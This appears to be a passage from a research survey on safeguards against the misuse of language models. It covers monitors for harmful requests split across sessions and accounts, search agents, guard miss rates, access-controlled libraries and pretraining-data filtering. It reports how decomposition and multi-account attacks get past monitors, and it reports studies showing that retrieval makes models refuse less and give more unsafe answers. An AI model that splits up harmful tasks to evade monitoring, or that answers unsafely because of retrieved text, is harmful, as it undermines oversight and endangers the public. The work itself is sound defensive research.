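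For each harmful trace, the team marked a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one trace, the agent commits to a harmful step at message 25, commits to the overall goal at message 67 and completes it with a tool call at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls from message 25 to message 68. The median window for decomposition is ten messages long.

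The team tested 17 monitor configurations. These are some of the decomposition results with Gemma 4, an open-weight model, as the judge. In the last two columns, each monitor can have a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful traces flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
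| The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, read with the conversation so far | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Key quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| The user's requests and tool results, with a prompt from Yueh-Han Chen's team | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

An AUC of about 0.95 means these monitors separate harmful traces from harmless ones very well. Yet even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window only half the time. The timing figures are also optimistic, because the team picked each threshold using the same traces it evaluated. Picking thresholds on separate traces lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

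Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The team inspected 21 of them and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. A provider might accept early flags because they still prevent the harm, but a monitor that flags this early may be reacting to an alarming subject rather than to anything the agent has done.

A further test supports that suspicion. The team cut harmful traces off at the point where the agent would first have committed to harm and had it refuse instead. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces. A real service would therefore have to investigate many users whose requests the agent had already refused.

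Judging actions did have one clear advantage, which was on prompt injection. The monitor that judged the latest action scored 0.985, while the one that judged the purpose of the conversation scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

The benchmark has important limits. A single model wrote all the agents' replies to the decomposition requests and simulated their tools. Language models also decided where each window opens, and two models that labelled the same 40 traces chose the same message 67.5% of the time. A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for a public chat service, where the guards of Cunningham and colleagues refused less than 0.1% of traffic. The tasks also end in actions, such as sending an e-mail. When the harm lies in what the user learns, there may be no tool call to show that it is complete, so the window would have to close when the generator supplies the last necessary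 part.

### Seven mildly suspicious messages

Even a monitor that remembers everything has to decide how much weak evidence is worth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each message

The likelihood ratio of a message is how many times more likely a user with harmful intent is to send it than a user without. Suppose the prior odds of harmful intent are 1 in 100,000. The monitor then reads seven independent messages, A to G, each three times as likely under harmful intent:

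(1 / 100,000) × 3⁷ = 2,187 / 100,000 ≈ 0.022

Odds of 0.022 correspond to a probability of 0.022 / 1.022, or about 2%. The messages have raised the odds by a factor of more than 2,000, but the user is still almost certainly harmless.

| Number of such messages | Probability of harmful intent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 7 | 2.1% |
| 11 | 64% |
| 15 | 99.3% |

Assuming independence makes the evidence look stronger than it usually is. A plasterer who asks about mould will probably ask about damp as well, so the second question adds little. If the first message has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each later one only 1.5, the probability after seven messages is about 0.03%.

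If about 2% of the users who send the seven messages have harmful intent, there are about 46 harmless senders for every harmful one. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 100 of whom have harmful intent. If all 100 send the seven messages, about 4,600 harmless users will send them too. The evidence is too weak to justify blocking everyone who sends them, which would cut off thousands of innocent people, but it does justify a review. The service could look at 4,700 cases more closely, using a slower classifier first and human reviewers for whatever remains.

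For some severe harms, even a 2% chance may be too high. If one success would be thousands of times worse than wrongly blocking one person, blocking would do less expected harm. Review can still be the better choice if the service holds back the next answer until the check is complete, because most harmless users then lose some time but keep their access. When there is no time for review, the service can refuse only the request that would complete the set, which harms the user much less than losing the account.

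### Fragments spread over sessions and accounts

A new session starts with an empty context unless an agent has saved notes from an earlier one, but the user can keep everything from past sessions. Isak and Dressman compared harmful projects that a user submitted in one message, over one conversation and over separate sessions. Across nine models and two projects, the average success rates were 18.7%, 26% and 37.4% respectively, although splitting the work made little difference with some models. A monitor that keeps one record per account can connect a person's sessions on that account, but not those on a second account.

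Some monitors therefore compare requests from different users. For example, *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a guard that retrieves related queries from other sessions before it classifies a new one. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on computer attacks divided among many accounts. Their monitor works in three steps:

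1. An ordinary guard scores each request for suspicion.
2. Software represents the request's meaning as a list of numbers and uses this to group it with similar requests from other accounts.
3. If a group has gathered enough suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

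The third step is slow but rare, so about 99% of traffic saw almost no extra delay. The monitor caught more attacks than an ordinary one at similar false-positive rates:

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor that links accounts | Ordinary monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% of attacks caught, at 2.35–3.09% false positives | 75.0% caught, at 2.72% |
| 100 | 65.8% caught, at 1.47% | 55% caught, at the same rate |

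Both monitors caught fewer attacks when harmless traffic increased, and the ratio of harmless to harmful traffic is far higher than 100 to 1 in real use. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean flagging about 1,500 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic. Linking accounts adds evidence, but these results support using it to choose cases for review, not to block people automatically.

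Sun and colleagues ask how well any such monitor could do. A service can observe requests and accounts, but not who combines the answers. One person with three accounts may look exactly like three strangers who each ask an innocent question, and a monitor with only this information must treat the two cases alike.

They derive the cost of this uncertainty for an attacker who gets only one try. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same help, the lowest attack success rate a monitor can achieve is:

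1 − *B* / *D* (or zero, if *B* is larger than *D*)

*B* is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Blocking one part is enough to stop a task, so the monitor does best to block the part that the fewest harmless users want. *D* is the total number of harmless requests for those parts across all tasks.

The team's test set has 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help, which gives a *D* of 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore mean refusing 17.5% of those harmless requests. The figure falls to about 0.8% if harmless users return with accounts the service recognises and attackers use new ones, but most of this reduction disappears if people can keep trying after a refusal.

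None of the monitors the team tested stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of these harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test set, the best practical monitor within those limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. *TwinGate* (2026), a system for traffic that a service can't trace to users, blocked nothing at the settings the team selected. Other settings that met the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

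A monitor with perfect information about what help each request provides, and a single record for all users, stopped every attack but refused 22.3% of the harmless requests. A hypothetical monitor that also had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing any harmless request. Reading the requests more carefully could not supply that extra information.

These results are much bleaker than those of Brown and colleagues in 2026, largely because the harmless traffic was different. In Brown's tests, harmless users were doing ordinary programming and web tasks, so related parts of an attack stood out. Sun and colleagues compared attackers with people who wanted exactly the same help. A general chat service may be closer to Brown's tests, while a service for professional biologists may be closer to Sun's.

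A filtered generator could make linking accounts somewhat easier. If users have to supply specialised documents, the same rare paper may turn up in several accounts, which would be stronger evidence of a connection than similar questions. But students who share a reading list would produce the same pattern, and this idea also needs testing.

### Retention, privacy and mistaken identity

To link requests over time, a service must keep records of them. If it deletes records after 30 days, it can't connect two fragments that arrive two months apart. If it keeps conversations for years, it holds an archive of its users' illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished research, which thieves might steal or a court might demand. Uploaded files add information about people who never used the service. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance and treat its false alarms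 as an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

A checklist like Magnet's requires only a row of yes-or-no marks for each user, so a service could delete the conversations behind it. But a record stating that someone has four of the six components of a weapon is itself sensitive, and a reviewer would need the conversations to check whether it was correct. As a compromise, the service could keep only the few exchanges that produced a mark, for a limited time.

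An account may also have more than one user. When members of a laboratory share an account, the monitor combines questions that different people asked for different reasons, which may make them look like one person with an alarming range of interests. A monitor that compares requests across all accounts risks combining strangers' questions in the same way.

Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, payment, rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials. Each makes it harder to use many accounts, but also makes the service harder to reach for people who lack the right documents or can't pay. A provider could limit this burden with access tiers that require identity checks only for people who want to work with sensitive material, though it would then have less evidence to connect other users' accounts.

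## Agents that search, and limits on what they may retrieve

A monitor that links sessions relies mostly on what users type and what they receive. It has less of this information when users work through an agent, which is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. A user may type a single sentence, after which the agent reads forty documents that the user never sees.

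### The search loop and its checkpoints

Suppose someone asks an agent for a report on why paint fails in old bathrooms. The agent works roughly like this:

1. It writes a plan, which might include finding out which moulds grow on plaster.
2. It writes a search query, and software sends the query to a search engine.
3. It picks a page from the results, and software puts the text into the context window.
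4. It writes a note of anything useful.
5. It writes the next query, often with words it has just read.

The loop repeats until the generator has enough for an answer. A guard can act at every step.

| Step | What the guard can check | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The purpose and the list of subtopics | Stop the task before any search | The plan may change after the first page |
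| Query | The search words, beside the user's request | Refuse to run the search, or send it to a restricted index | Ordinary words can find a hazardous page |
| Result | The page's address, then its text | Drop the page or a passage | There are many pages and little time |
| Note | The note and the pages behind it | Delete the note or label it | A short note may not reveal its subject |
| Answer | The answer, the request and the tool results | Withhold the answer | The user may already have seen the agent's working |

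The search query is the last step before retrieved knowledge enters the session, so the generator could help keep dangerous knowledge out by refusing to search for anything harmful. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eleven models harmful requests and the option to search. Ten ran a search in response to at least 5% of the requests, and six did so for at least 26.7%.

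The weakness in the last row also exists in practice, because many services show users what an agent is doing as it works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that users could briefly see disallowed biological information in the agent's displayed work even when a guard blocks the final answer. The company considers the risk limited because it doubts the glimpses would be detailed enough to act on.

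### Knowledge the user never supplied

An agent that searches repeatedly can gather specialist knowledge one page at a time. The first page it reads on bathroom mould might name a species, a search for that name might find a thesis, and the thesis might cite the paper with the measurements. The user doesn't need to know any of these terms, whereas someone who pastes in a paper has to find it first.

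Test results for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent give some idea of how much this kind of searching adds. The agent was released in July 2025 with a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search, including some that required a fact found in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

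With only ten questions, a model with o3's success rate would get four or more right by luck about 5% of the time, if the questions were equally hard. SecureBio also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model. But the agent did only about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from reading several sources, so search is the most likely explanation for the difference. SecureBio's testers found the agent's citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach.

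### Notes, memory and sub-agents

A long search produces more text than the context window can hold, so agents write notes and discard the pages. A large task may also involve sub-agents, which are additional copies of a model, each with its own context window. A sub-agent might read the thesis on mould and return three sentences to the main agent.

A guard on the main agent then receives only three sentences about temperature and humidity, without the title, the author or the surrounding chapter. An exchange classifier has the same problem, because the thesis is no longer part of the exchange. Saved memory makes this problem worse, because a note from March can enter a session in June, when the service may already have deleted the page and the record of the search.

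When Nawal and colleagues replaced full pages with summaries, the answers were still more harmful than without retrieval, by an average of 0.58 points on a scale from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They did not study notes carried from one session to another.

Computer security offers a remedy, which is to attach a label to sensitive information and track where it goes. A guard labels each page when it screens it, and each note inherits the strictest label in the context where the generator wrote it:

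label(note) = strictest of {label(page₁), …, label(pageₙ)}

The label stays with a note when it is saved to memory or passed to other agents, so later guards don't have to recognise a hazard from a few sentences without context. But the label would also spread to harmless notes. If 2% of pages are restricted, an agent that reads 40 pages has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of reading at least one restricted page, and every note it writes after that would be restricted. The service could instead record which pages each note draws on, but it would have to rely on the generator to report them correctly.

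OpenAI launched the ChatGPT agent with memory switched off because prompt injection might make the agent reveal stored information. This also kept retrieved material from reaching later sessions through memory, although a user could still save a spreadsheet the agent had made and upload it in a later session.

### Does an ignorant generator search less well?

A filtered generator lacks some of the specialist terms needed to find the best papers, so its first queries may be poor. No published experiment appears to have compared filtered and unfiltered models as search agents, but two studies of ordinary models are relevant.

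Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, measured how often a model with only 3 billion parameters found the Wikipedia articles it needed to check a factual claim. With four rounds of searching, the needed articles appeared among the top five results 16.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for a single search. After the team used software to improve the queries, the four-round figure rose to 49.7%. The wording of a query therefore matters a great deal, and extra rounds did not make up for bad wording. A filtered generator could learn better terms from the first pages it reads, as in the mould example, but this result suggests that it won't always do so. Current agents search much more skilfully than the model tested.

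The generator must also recognise a useful page among useless ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models got 4% to 10% right without documents and 82% to 92% with a document containing the answer, much like the filtered models in the open-book test. When the useful evidence was scarcer and mixed with distracting documents, they got only 20% to 33%. An agent searching the open web usually faces these harder conditions, so the open-book test probably overstates what a filtered model can do by searching for itself.

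Recognising a dangerous page is a separate skill. Experiments by Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can learn to refuse a whole subject but may struggle to tell its hazardous parts from its harmless ones. If so, an agent not trained to tell them apart could copy a dangerous passage into a note as readily as a harmless one.

A generator can also look safer than it is because it lacks information. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave models harmful questions with random documents, many refusals were only statements that the documents lacked the information. Such refusals stop once the agent finds the right page, so a developer who tests a filtered generator without its search tool may think it is being cautious when it only lacks the information to answer.

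### How retrieval changes refusals

Search can change a generator's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. For each question, a keyword search picked the five best-matching paragraphs from about 20 million in English Wikipedia. The models answered once without the paragraphs and once with them, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. These are the shares of unsafe answers for four of the models:

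| Model | No documents | Five safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

With retrieval, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 9.2% of the time overall. Unsafe documents made its answers far more likely to be unsafe, but only 5.3% of searches returned any, so 82% of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. If a guard had removed every unsafe document and the model had then answered the affected questions as safely as the rest, the rate would have fallen only to about 7.9%.

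An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, as when it turned a passage about countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. At other times it added knowledge from its weights, despite an instruction to use only the documents. Gemma-7B's low rate with safe documents seems to reflect poor use of the documents rather than caution, since it answered only 42.5% of harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2%.

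The models received a different instruction when they had documents, so the instruction may account for part of the change. Yu and colleagues suspect something similar in agents, whose prompts emphasise finding and summarising information. They built agents from five models, some with access to Wikipedia and others with access to the web, and compared them with the same models without retrieval. They also tested "uncensored" versions, in which someone had disabled the mechanism behind refusals. On one of their two tests of harmful requests, the models refused this often:

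| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompt | Uncensored, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% | Not tested |

The margins of error are as large as 12 points, but every model refused less often with retrieval. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. It reversed most of the drop in refusals for three models and none of it for the other two. On both tests of harmful requests, every agent refused at least as often as the uncensored version of its model. Yu and colleagues also say that retrieval agents are often less safe than uncensored models, but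 for refusals that is true only on their tests of social bias.

A single retrieved document was enough to lower the refusal rate, and adding more documents or improving the search made little difference. The team concludes that the mere presence of retrieved text causes the drop. Two 2026 studies that controlled what the documents contained cast doubt on this conclusion.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models on 346 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They gave each model no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer and least often when the documents were random. With on-topic documents that lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers no more often than they did without documents, and Phi-4 did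 so slightly more often. Only Qwen2.5-7B became clearly less safe, a pattern An and colleagues had reported for most of their models.

Nawal and colleagues controlled which page each agent retrieved. Across eight open-weight models, average harmfulness was 1.80 without retrieval, 1.72 with an irrelevant page and 2.66 with a relevant one, so the increase depended on relevance. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. The harmful details in those answers were often missing from the page, which suggests that the page had prompted the model to use information from its training. Among commercial models, the warning pages added only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Gemini.

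None of these teams tested a hazard-filtered generator. Filtering should reduce the harm when a page prompts a model to use its own knowledge, because a filtered model has less to use. It offers no such help when the page contains the answer, the case in which Indira Saravanan and Fraser found the most unsafe answers.

Seven of the eight models gave less harmful answers when the agent had fetched the page in response to an earlier, neutral request than when it fetched the page and answered in one turn. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has begun to act on a request is less likely to refuse it. A developer could therefore separate fetching from answering, but this removed only about a quarter of the added harm on average.

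### What developers screen

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the ChatGPT agent as a "High" capability model in biology and chemistry, and the agent's system card describes the safeguards in unusual detail. A fast classifier first flags content about biology. A reasoning model then compares the flagged content with a list of threat categories to determine whether the user may see it. The system covers all of the agent's traffic and scans "user messages, external tool calls, and the final model output". A tool call is what the agent sends out, such as a search query. In the card, OpenAI does not say whether the system also scans the text that comes back.

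In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology content. On a set of deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of hazardous content, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. If both catch rates held for the same material and the errors were independent, the two together would catch about 80% of hazardous content. Ordinary misuse should be easier to spot than the hard examples, which included attacks that had fooled an earlier version.

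FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. But it considered this monitoring more robust than checking only the answer, because the monitor can take the model's apparent intent into account.

OpenAI also tested whether the guarded agent helped novices. People with scientific or technical training outside biology took hour-long quizzes about two biological threats, using either the agent or ordinary search engines. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% with search engines. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. The study was too small to detect anything but a large difference. OpenAI cites it as evidence that users are unlikely to gather dangerous knowledge in harmless-looking pieces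 across sessions. But in the same card, OpenAI says it expects serious misuse to take weeks or months, so hour-long quizzes are weak evidence about that kind of misuse.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when acting as an agent, including when the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request. This claim covers the generator's own behaviour, not whether a guard reads each fetched page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in its alignment section, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and the fall in refusals that An's and Yu's teams measured illustrates why.

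Anthropic's exchange classifiers cover search results only if the service passes the results to them. The probes in Anthropic's final design and in Gemini don't depend on this, because the generator has already processed the results. But Google's published tests were on offensive cybersecurity, so they don't show how a probe would respond to a hazardous biology paper.

Ready-made guards may work poorly for a service that does screen search results. When Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their pages, it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly helped with a harmful act. When they paired these pages with openly harmful requests, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When the requests gave no sign of harmful intent, it flagged only 35.0% of pairs with the same pages, so its output depended much more on the request than on the page.

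### Blocked sites and curated indexes

A provider can also limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI blocks the ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. It also limits downloads through the agent's terminal to images and certain datasets, such as commonly used official ones. Both limits are based on addresses and types of request, so they don't require judging a page's content.

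Blocking a site makes sense if it exists mainly for illegal purposes. A hazardous paper is more likely to be on a journal's website among thousands of harmless ones, and blocking the journal would cut off all of them. The same findings may also appear in a preprint, a thesis, a set of slides and a review article. If a guard had a 90% chance of catching each of these five versions, and its errors were independent, it would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of catching them all and a 41% chance of letting the agent read at least one. Close copies would tend to pass or fail together, which would bring the risk nearer to 10%, but slides and scanned theses differ enough that a guard can miss one even if it catches the other versions.

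With a curated index, the agent can search only documents that someone has approved, so new web pages stay out until someone adds them. The index covers less than the open web. An index for a hospital or an engineering firm may still serve its users well, but a general assistant that could not search the news or find an obscure manual would lose much of its value.

Even reputable sources need screening. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used only Wikipedia articles to produce 987 harmful questions, along with passages that answered them. Only eight of the questions concerned biological weapons, so Wikipedia may be fairly safe on that subject, but a library of research papers would probably contain far more such passages.

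### Opening a library only to vetted users

An index can also have sections that only some users may search. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, suggest a library of sensitive papers open only to trusted users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes how a provider might decide whom to trust. A government certificate, for instance, is much harder to fake than a reason given in the chat for asking a dual-use question.

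In Wybitul's example, anyone can get basic biology, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and the most sensitive material requires a biosafety certificate. Existing services can check an identity for less than $2 per user. Applied to a library, the process might run as follows:

1. A researcher applies with proof of identity, details of an employer and project, and any certificate the material requires.
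2. The provider gives the account an access tier for a limited period.
3. When the agent searches, the retriever considers only documents that the account may open, which are those where tier(user) ≥ tier(document).
4. Software logs the account, the query, the documents and the time.
5. Reviewers investigate unusual activity and can withdraw access.

The retriever should apply the rule before it ranks the documents. If it ranks everything and then hides the restricted results, stray titles or gaps in the list may reveal what the library contains. Notes from a restricted session need to keep their labels, or they could carry the library's contents into an ordinary session.

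Filtering makes the access check much simpler. An unfiltered generator can answer from memory, so the provider has to classify each answer before deciding whether to release it, and classifiers make mistakes. If the knowledge exists only in the library, the provider classifies each document once, and a cleverly worded prompt cannot change the account's tier. Wybitul considers training a separate model for each level of access but rejects this as impractical because a provider might need dozens. A single filtered generator with a tiered library would provide much the same separation. Wybitul did not test the proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of the library version.

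Wybitul argues that access tiers can't leave legitimate users worse off if the provider applies them to requests it would otherwise refuse, since a scientist who objects to the check would have been refused anyway. This argument doesn't hold when the provider restricts material that used to be open. Wybitul estimates that a check on every pathogen question would affect only 0.85% of queries, but it could affect nearly all of a virologist's queries.

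Some people would fail the check through no fault of their own, such as students without a laboratory position, independent researchers and scientists whose countries issue no suitable certificate. Wybitul suggests manual approval for the last group, which would be slow. The logs are also a problem because they link users' real names to their unpublished ideas. A vetted user can also pass an answer to someone else or lose control of an account. OpenAI acknowledges that the safety of its planned programme depends partly on the security of participating organisations.

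OpenAI was building that programme for biodefence and the life sciences when it released the ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but requests for help with weapons would remain blocked. The company would consider each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use before granting access. By September 2026 it was applying a similar idea to cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* said that a group of testers would be the first to use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider defensive access to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme. Both arrangements give approved users access to more of a model's capabilities, whereas the library that O'Brien and colleagues suggest would give them more documents.

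Restricting access to a library protects only the material that people can't find elsewhere. Many of its papers would come from journals or public archives, and an agent with open web search could fetch them for a user who had failed every access check. The restriction would still protect unpublished data, paywalled material and the provider's selection of the most useful papers. That selection could save a beginner a lot of searching.

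To protect the rest, the provider would have to restrict web search as well. It could send sensitive queries from unvetted accounts to a curated index and leave other searches alone. That requires a guard that can identify sensitive queries, even those phrased in ordinary words, before the agent has found anything. A mistake would also do more harm, because a student without a certificate would lose access to both the library and the public papers that an ordinary search engine would find.

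## How much of the work returns to detection

Limiting what an agent may search for still requires a guard that can recognise a sensitive query. Developers filter training data partly so that they can rely less on such guards.

### Two services with the same guard

Imagine two hosted services that use the same guard. One runs an unfiltered model and the other a hazard-filtered one. Someone with a harmful goal tries to get help from each, and three quantities determine the chance of success:

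- *m* is the guard's miss rate when the user supplies no document and relies on what the model remembers.
- *p* is the chance that the user can obtain a document containing everything the task needs.
- *q* is the guard's miss rate when the user supplies that document.

With the unfiltered model, the user can take whichever route is better. With the filtered model, only the document route is open:

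- unfiltered model: max(*m*, *pq*)
- filtered model: *pq*

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real service. They assume that *m* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.8.

| Miss rate with a document (*q*) | Success, unfiltered model | Success, filtered model | Reduction from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 1.6% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| 0.08 | 6.4% | 6.4% | None |

Filtering stops helping once *q* reaches *m*/*p*, which is 0.0625 here. Its benefit therefore depends on the ratio of the guard's two miss rates, not on how good the guard is overall. If the provider halves both rates, fewer users succeed on either service, but filtering still reduces success by the same percentage.

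The formula leaves a lot out. Changing one assumption at a time gives these reductions from filtering, again with invented numbers:

| Assumption | *q* = 0.02 | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 68% | 20% | None |
| The user looks for a document before choosing a route | 68% | 20% | 14% |
| The user makes 100 independent attempts | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| The filter leaves two-thirds of the memory route open | 33% | 20% | None |
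| The filtered model can use only half the documents that the unfiltered model can | 84% | 60% | 50% |

In the original formula, the user commits to a route in advance. In practice, people can look for a document first and fall back on the model's memory if they find nothing. Filtering removes that fallback, so it helps somewhat even when *q* is high.

If users can keep trying, any guard with a fixed miss rate eventually fails, and the filter then stops only the 20% of users who can't find a document. Real providers can close accounts, which is one reason to use a stateful monitor to link repeated attempts.

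The last row could matter more than the others, but it has the least evidence. The open-book test suggests a small effect for short abstracts, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for long papers and difficult tasks.

The formula also treats success as all or nothing. A user who gets two useful steps out of five counts as a failure, although those steps may save weeks of work.

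### What is known about the guard's miss rate without a document

*m* is the chance that one person's whole effort succeeds, and that person may send thousands of queries. The attack rates from Anthropic's tests measure failures per query, so they can't be used as *m*. *m* also varies with skill and patience, so a provider would need separate values for casual users and experts.

Filtering reduces the dangerous knowledge a model can recall but may not remove all of it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the corresponding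 margin by about 42% in ordinary multiple choice and eliminated it in the harder format. Neither figure translates directly into a share of users who would succeed, because a task that needs ten facts in a row may become impossible when a model loses a third of them.

Some knowledge survives filtering because it is scattered through harmless documents. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from short phrases in English text. They also randomly flipped some of their filter's labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text, including more harmless text, can compensate if the developer has enough computing power for training.

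### Which documents a user can obtain

The value of *p* depends on the kind of knowledge the task needs. For published science, it is close to 1 on any service with web search, because the agent can find the paper. Filtering then adds little unless the guard does better with the document than without it.

Know-how is often scattered over many sources, with no single one sufficient. Suppose a task needs four pieces of information from four places, and the user has an 80% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all four is 41% (0.8⁴). An unfiltered model may have absorbed all four in training. If it has, and the guard works equally well whether the knowledge comes from the model's weights or from context, filtering cuts the user's chance of success by 59%. Filtering therefore helps most when the knowledge is scattered.

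Scattered know-how is also the hardest kind to filter out of training data, because fragments remain in documents that the filter keeps. GPT-2 learned some French this way, from text left behind after non-English pages were removed. Search agents are getting better at collecting such know-how. No published study appears to have measured *p* for it, although the ChatGPT agent's results on obscure literature questions suggest that *p* is rising.

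Unpublished details are in neither the training data nor the search results, so filtering makes no difference: the unfiltered model doesn't have them either. An insider who has a document containing them can give it to either model.

### Whether a document helps the guard or distracts it

A supplied document can make the topic easier to detect, because a paper full of technical terms is hard to overlook, whereas a short question to an unfiltered model may look ordinary. Rathi and Radford also expect a filtered model to reason at length, which would give the guard more to read. The provider of a filtered model can therefore reserve its slower checks for sessions that contain documents. That saves less on a service that searches the web by default, because most sessions there contain documents.

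Other evidence suggests that *q* may be higher than *m*. In tests by She and colleagues, harmless documents raised the guards' average miss rate by about 7 percentage points. If *m* is 0.05, the same increase would make *q* 0.12, nearly twice the break-even value in the example. But a hazardous paper might affect a guard differently.

Results on the pages that Nawal and colleagues collected come closer to measuring how much of the work returns to detection. Llama Guard 3 missed about 14% of the helpful pages when the request was openly harmful, but 65% when the request gave no sign of harmful intent. Careful users can phrase their requests to hide such intent, so the second figure is more relevant to them. However, it applies to a single ready-made guard, and exchange classifiers built for one hazard may do far better.

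None of these studies measured *m* and *q* for the same guard and the same harmful goals, which the comparison requires. The sign of the effect is therefore still unknown, and so is whether filtering removes most of the original success rate or hardly any of it.

### The argument that search makes filtering nearly redundant

Suppose a developer builds a perfect filter, so the weights contain nothing about the hazardous subject. A hosted model with search can still fetch the knowledge and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer must either add a guard that stops the model from using hazardous documents or train the model to decline to use them. Sceptics argue that if this protection works, it should also work on knowledge in the weights, and the filter is unnecessary. If it doesn't work, users can get around the filter.

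Shumailov and colleagues made the first half of this argument in 2024. They questioned whether removing knowledge could remain a primary means of control in the long term, but did not claim that it was useless.

Newer models strengthen the argument for detection. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but acknowledge that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip past the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool supplies. Their largest model was far too small to show whether this happens.

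Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* project, has become less optimistic about filtering. In 2025 his team suggested in a footnote that a model adds little when users could search for the documents themselves. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) calls this a mistake that came from thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. He says he already knows how to code but still gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments. By the same reasoning, a person who can already read a dangerous paper might get a great deal of help from a model in using it.

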